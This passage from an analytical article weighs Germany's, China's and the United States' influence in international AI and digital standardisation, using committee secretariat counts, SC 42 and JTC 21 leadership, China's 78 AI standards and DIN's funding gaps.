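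The international route was not reliably faster either. JTC 21 approved the project for EN 18286 in October 2024 and had an adopted standard 21 months later. Smith reported that by the autumn of 2025 the draft had overtaken the international standard on logging. This single comparison is weak evidence, especially because JTC 21 could borrow the management clauses. But Hallensleben had listed delays in international work as a risk the year before, and had recommended adopting a text only when it was almost finished.

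Two speakers at the webinar made points similar to Winterhalter's appeal for more German experts. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who led JTC 21's group on cybersecurity, complained that too few experts, particularly German ones, were doing the writing, and added "wer schreibt der bleibt" ("whoever writes, stays"). Deussen said that civil society groups, universities, IT companies, consultants and the medical device industry dominated the discussion, and asked companies from other industries to join.

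Both were recruiting for the European committee. The German AI committee, by contrast, had organised its working groups to match SC 42's and assigned JTC 21's projects to them case by case. A German manufacturer that can spare one engineer and is mainly worried about the AI Act would do better to send the engineer to JTC 21, unless its concern is logging or the accuracy of language software, because the text on those subjects comes from SC 42.

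## What the counts of committee leadership show about Germany, China and the United States

Winterhalter told the *Tagesspiegel* that Chinese representatives increasingly dominate the key committees for the digital economy. DIN's own counts don't support so strong a claim. China has increased its committee leadership from a low start, but Germany still runs more ISO committees than any other country, and an American body took on the secretariat of SC 42. The claim is more convincing for a few newer fields, such as quantum technology, where China has proposed much of the work.

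### Who runs the committees

Germany holds 17.1% of all ISO secretariats, according to the International Standardisation Barometer that DIN published in 2026. It holds 28.7% of the secretariats in CEN, according to Gabler's article for KAN. DIN announced the Barometer's results under a headline about China doubling its share.

That headline gives no starting year. *Normungspolitik in China*, a 2022 position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, puts China's share of ISO committee and subcommittee secretariats at 5% in 2011 and 8.2% in 2018. Doubling since 2011 would bring China to about 10%, and doubling since 2018 to about 16%, both still below Germany's share. The lower figure seems more likely, because Gabler cites the Barometer and still calls Germany "almost unrivalled" in shaping international standards.

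DIN's older figures allow a closer comparison. The table draws on *Internationale Normung und Standardisierung im Bereich neuer Technologien*, Gabler's (2021) slides for the Bundestag. The secretariat figures come from a slide marked 2019, except for China's IEC total, which Bitkom counted in April 2021.

| Country | Share of ISO secretariats | IEC secretariats | New ISO committees proposed, 2017–2021 |
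|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17.36% | 37 | 2 |
| United States | 13.73% | 29 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 10.63% | 21 | 7 |
| Japan | 10.23% | 28 | 4 |
| France | 10.09% | 23 | 5 |
| China | 8.34% | 11 | 4 |

The ISO percentages are consistent with a total of 743 secretariats, of which Germany held 129, the United States 102 and China 62. Bitkom counted 64 for China in April 2021, a gain of only about two. If ISO has roughly the same number of secretariats today, Germany's fall from 17.36% to 17.1% is a loss of two.

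The standards bodies of Germany, Britain, France, Sweden and Italy together held 44% of the secretariats. China has about a sixth of the world economy and Germany less than a twentieth, so Germany had the outsized share. Some decline in that share would be normal as other countries train their own experts, and wouldn't prove that anyone had displaced Germany.

The last column is more worrying for Germany, which ran more than a sixth of the existing committees but proposed only two of the 31 new ones, half as many as China. A country that relies on its old committees may have little say in new subjects. The OECD similarly warned in 2022 that the digital transition could challenge Germany's position as a rule-maker. But Britain proposed seven new committees and France five, so Germany was further behind them than behind China.

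China's share of leadership posts grew faster in the working groups, where, according to Bitkom, it rose from 2% of ISO secretariats in 2011 to 6.6% in 2018. In 2020 China led the development of 121 ISO standards, or 7.4% of those published that year. Bitkom concluded that China's influence was growing but that China was far from dominating the technical leadership posts. Gabler had co-written the paper with four others, and its assessment was calmer than the one Winterhalter gave the newspaper.

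### Quantum technology and SC 42

An average across all of ISO could hide a concentrated Chinese push into digital subjects. In 2021 Gabler gave three examples of new digital work in ISO and the IEC. China led on quantum computing and on digital twins, which are software models of physical objects or systems, while South Korea led on augmented and virtual reality. The Chinese standards body had promised experts and other resources for the new subcommittee on digital twins. The question "Deutsche Experten?" ("German experts?") appears below the examples on Gabler's slide.

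The strongest evidence for Winterhalter's warning comes from quantum technology. According to the Chinese state media report *China erzielt neue Fortschritte bei internationalen Standards für Quantentechnologie* (2026), all three quantum standards that ISO and the IEC have published began as Chinese initiatives, and China is leading work on five more. A count of secretariats would not show this, because a country can lead a project in a committee that another country runs. However, the same report mentions a new project on single-photon devices that China proposed jointly with the United States and Canada.

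Leadership in SC 42 is more mixed. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) took on the secretariat when ISO and the IEC set up the committee in 2017. Gabler (2019), in *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*, lists the convenors, who lead the working groups, as of June 2019. Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China each convened one of the five main groups. Germany convened a sixth group, run jointly with another subcommittee, on what AI means for the governance of organisations.

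Some of these posts mattered more than others. China's group, on computational approaches, had one proposed project, an overview report. Ireland's group, on trustworthiness, had five, including the risk management guidance that later became ISO/IEC 23894. Canada's group had the terminology and the framework for machine learning systems. JTC 21 later adopted both, so a European who wanted to influence the standards that would reach Europe had more reason in 2019 to watch the Canadian convenor than the Chinese one.

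German experts also took part. The German AI committee had 36 active members in 2019, when DIN's committees normally had no more than about 21. It sent 17 delegates to the Canadian-led group and ten to the Irish-led one, and planned to send about 11 to the Chinese-led one. This suggests that Germany had not left AI to others, although the numbers don't measure how much the delegates wrote.

By December 2025 SC 42 had five main working groups and five joint ones, according to the annual report of DIN's information technology committee. The joint groups covered testing, health, functional safety, language processing and the assessment of AI systems. The joint group on governance that Germany had convened was no longer on the list. DIN's information technology committee did not run the secretariat of any SC 42 group, although it ran several for working groups outside SC 42. The German AI committee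 and its four subgroups still met 43 times that year, so Germany was putting a lot of effort into the work despite leading little of it.

DIN does lead in some digital fields. It has run the international subcommittee on IT security since 1990, and at European level it has the secretariats for cybersecurity, quantum technology and digital product passports. The IT security subcommittee is a useful test of Gabler's slogan that whoever makes the standard has the market. Despite DIN's long tenure there, the largest security software companies are still mostly American.

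### China's 78 AI standards

Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China's market regulator counts 78 international AI standards as Chinese-led, of which 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance, security and human-computer interaction. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 technical standards bodies worked on them.

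Xinhua doesn't identify the international organisations involved or say how many of the 78 standards are finished. The total may combine published standards with drafts, and work in SC 42 with work in other committees or outside ISO and the IEC. Dividing it by the number of SC 42's standards would therefore not give China's share of them. An official who wants a large total also has a reason to count a smart city standard as an AI standard.

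Even so, the number suggests a sustained effort, and the foundational standards deserve Germany's attention because they could affect many industries. The regulator also says that China and several other countries have jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. It calls this the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. China will need other countries' votes to turn the proposal into an ISO or IEC standard, but those countries will be amending a text that China helped write.

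### Three systems and their strategies

ISO secretariats account for only part of each country's influence, because Europe adopts international standards systematically and the United States doesn't. Large private American standards organisations regard themselves as international and don't need to go through ISO. A count of ISO secretariats therefore probably understates American influence on digital technology.

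China's standards system has become less centralised. In DIN's *How China is shaping international standardization* (2025), Betty Xu, who represents the European standards bodies in China, explains that the government reformed the system in 2017 to give the market a larger role. China now has five levels of standards, from national standards to those of single companies. Industry associations can also write standards, and the number registered to do so rose from 400 in 2021 to 8,445 by October 2024. But Xu says the national government remains the driving force.

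In October 2021 the government published a strategy in which it promised to increase China's influence on international standards and to convert 85% of them into Chinese standards by 2025. Xu's organisation estimated the actual rate at only 60% to 70%. A German company therefore cannot assume that meeting an international standard will get its product into China, even if Chinese experts led the work on that standard.

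The Chinese government can also spread its own standards without ISO. According to Bitkom, infrastructure projects in countries that have joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, use Chinese standards. If a Chinese company builds a port's control system to a Chinese standard, later suppliers may have to follow it. Counts of secretariats don't measure this kind of influence, and Germany could do little to counter it by sending another expert to SC 42.

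Access is also uneven. A foreign company with a European subsidiary can join European standards work, but Bitkom says China has kept European chip companies out of some groups in its information security committee. This complaint is better founded than the one about Chinese dominance. Resolving it requires negotiations with Beijing, which Bitkom recommended, in addition to more Germans in ISO.

The United States has also treated standards as strategic for some time. Gabler told the Bundestag in 2021 that the House of Representatives had commissioned a $1 million study of China's influence in international standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called on American officials to use their country's position in standards bodies to promote American values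 and counter authoritarian influence.

China's official statements are more cooperative. Its market regulator describes the 78 AI standards as global public goods, though it also says they draw on Chinese industrial practice. At home, the government has tied AI standards to regulation. SESEC's *SESE VI May June 2026 Newsletter* (2026), from the office that Xu runs, reports a pilot programme for the ethics review of AI that involves standardisation. Xu expects China to put more effort and money into international standards because it relies on exports. DIN makes the same argument for Germany, and two exporting countries can both gain from a common standard.

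### What a secretariat can and cannot do

A secretariat must not favour the country that provides it. But Bitkom says technical experts agree that secretariats have enormous influence, because they structure and coordinate the process. A secretariat might, for example, put a disputed draft at the end of a crowded agenda or push for an early vote. It cannot cast other members' votes, though, so a delegation with allies can still defeat the draft.

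Higher office matters less for individual standards. Chinese officials have served as president of ISO, president of the IEC and head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. According to Bitkom, such positions help their holders set the agenda but give them relatively little influence over the content of a standard. The same is presumably true of Winterhalter's four years as a vice president of ISO.

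Knowing what China proposes and what happens to those proposals would be more useful than counting the committees it leads. Gabler gave the Bundestag four examples that worried her, including a project on digital identities for clothing and one on systems that track the position of personnel. She feared that such systems would store data centrally where a government outside Europe could see it, and that radio tags in clothes could be used to locate the people wearing them. These are serious objections to the content of a standard, regardless of which country holds the secretariat.

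Proposals can change as other countries comment on them, so to show that China had prevailed, one would have to compare its first drafts with the published standards and see which of its demands survived. A simple count also gives the same weight to a standard that lets a government track people as to a glossary that nobody disputed.

Counting by country also treats each country as a single actor, although the chair of the German AI committee, Deussen, works for Microsoft. He may represent the committee's agreed position faithfully, and Microsoft may not object to it. A Chinese company that sells abroad can also have good commercial reasons to want an open standard, whatever its government prefers, but the state's role in the Chinese system gives it less freedom to say so.

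Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's study *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) supports this distinction. She found that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily worked together on technical AI standards, while governments were much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organisations. She attributed the difference to who the members were, what they were discussing and what they stood to gain from agreement. Her analysis was preliminary, but it suggests that the danger is greatest where people settle a political question in a technical text without noticing.

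Germany has itself relied on Chinese support. DIN and DKE proposed a joint ISO and IEC committee on digital product passports, and China confirmed its support at a meeting in Qingdao in 2025, according to DKE's *SGSCC 2025 in Qingdao, China*. At the end of that year, ISO and the IEC agreed to create the committee. By the summer of 2026, China had a mirror committee for it. Germany set the agenda in a new digital field, and Chinese participation made the resulting standards more useful to German exporters.

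### Money and experts

Germany's more immediate problem is paying for the posts it already holds. A funding gap led DIN's information technology committee to consider giving up the European cybersecurity secretariat in 2025, and other secretariats also lacked funding. DIN's *CEN- und ISO-Sekretariate* (2024) lists the secretariats that needed financial support for DIN to continue them successfully from 2025, covering at least 20 groups of subjects. These include cybersecurity, biotechnology and 3D printing, but also tools, pressure vessels and protective equipment, established industries in which Germany's position is supposed to be secure.

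DIN has an interest in making the shortage sound urgent, since it used the list to help raise money. But the threat to the cybersecurity secretariat brought in more money, so companies and ministries evidently respond better when told what a particular post costs than when given a general warning about China.

One of DIN's coordination offices drew the same connection in its report for 2025, writing that China was advancing international standards on a scale and at a speed that Europe could match only if it acted together. It said DIN should work out with the federal government how to pay for secretariats. In 2021, Gabler had already suggested quick public funding for strategically important secretariats, incentives for scientists, and the use of government officials as experts. She contrasted the immense resources of state-run standards bodies with Germany's difficulty in finding money,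 and noted that only a few experts were available on some subjects.

If money is that short, Germany shouldn't defend its 17.1% share. It could give up a secretariat on an old subject where a French or Japanese successor would do equally well, and spend the money on people who can write AI standards. Its share would fall in the next Barometer, but its influence on AI might well grow.
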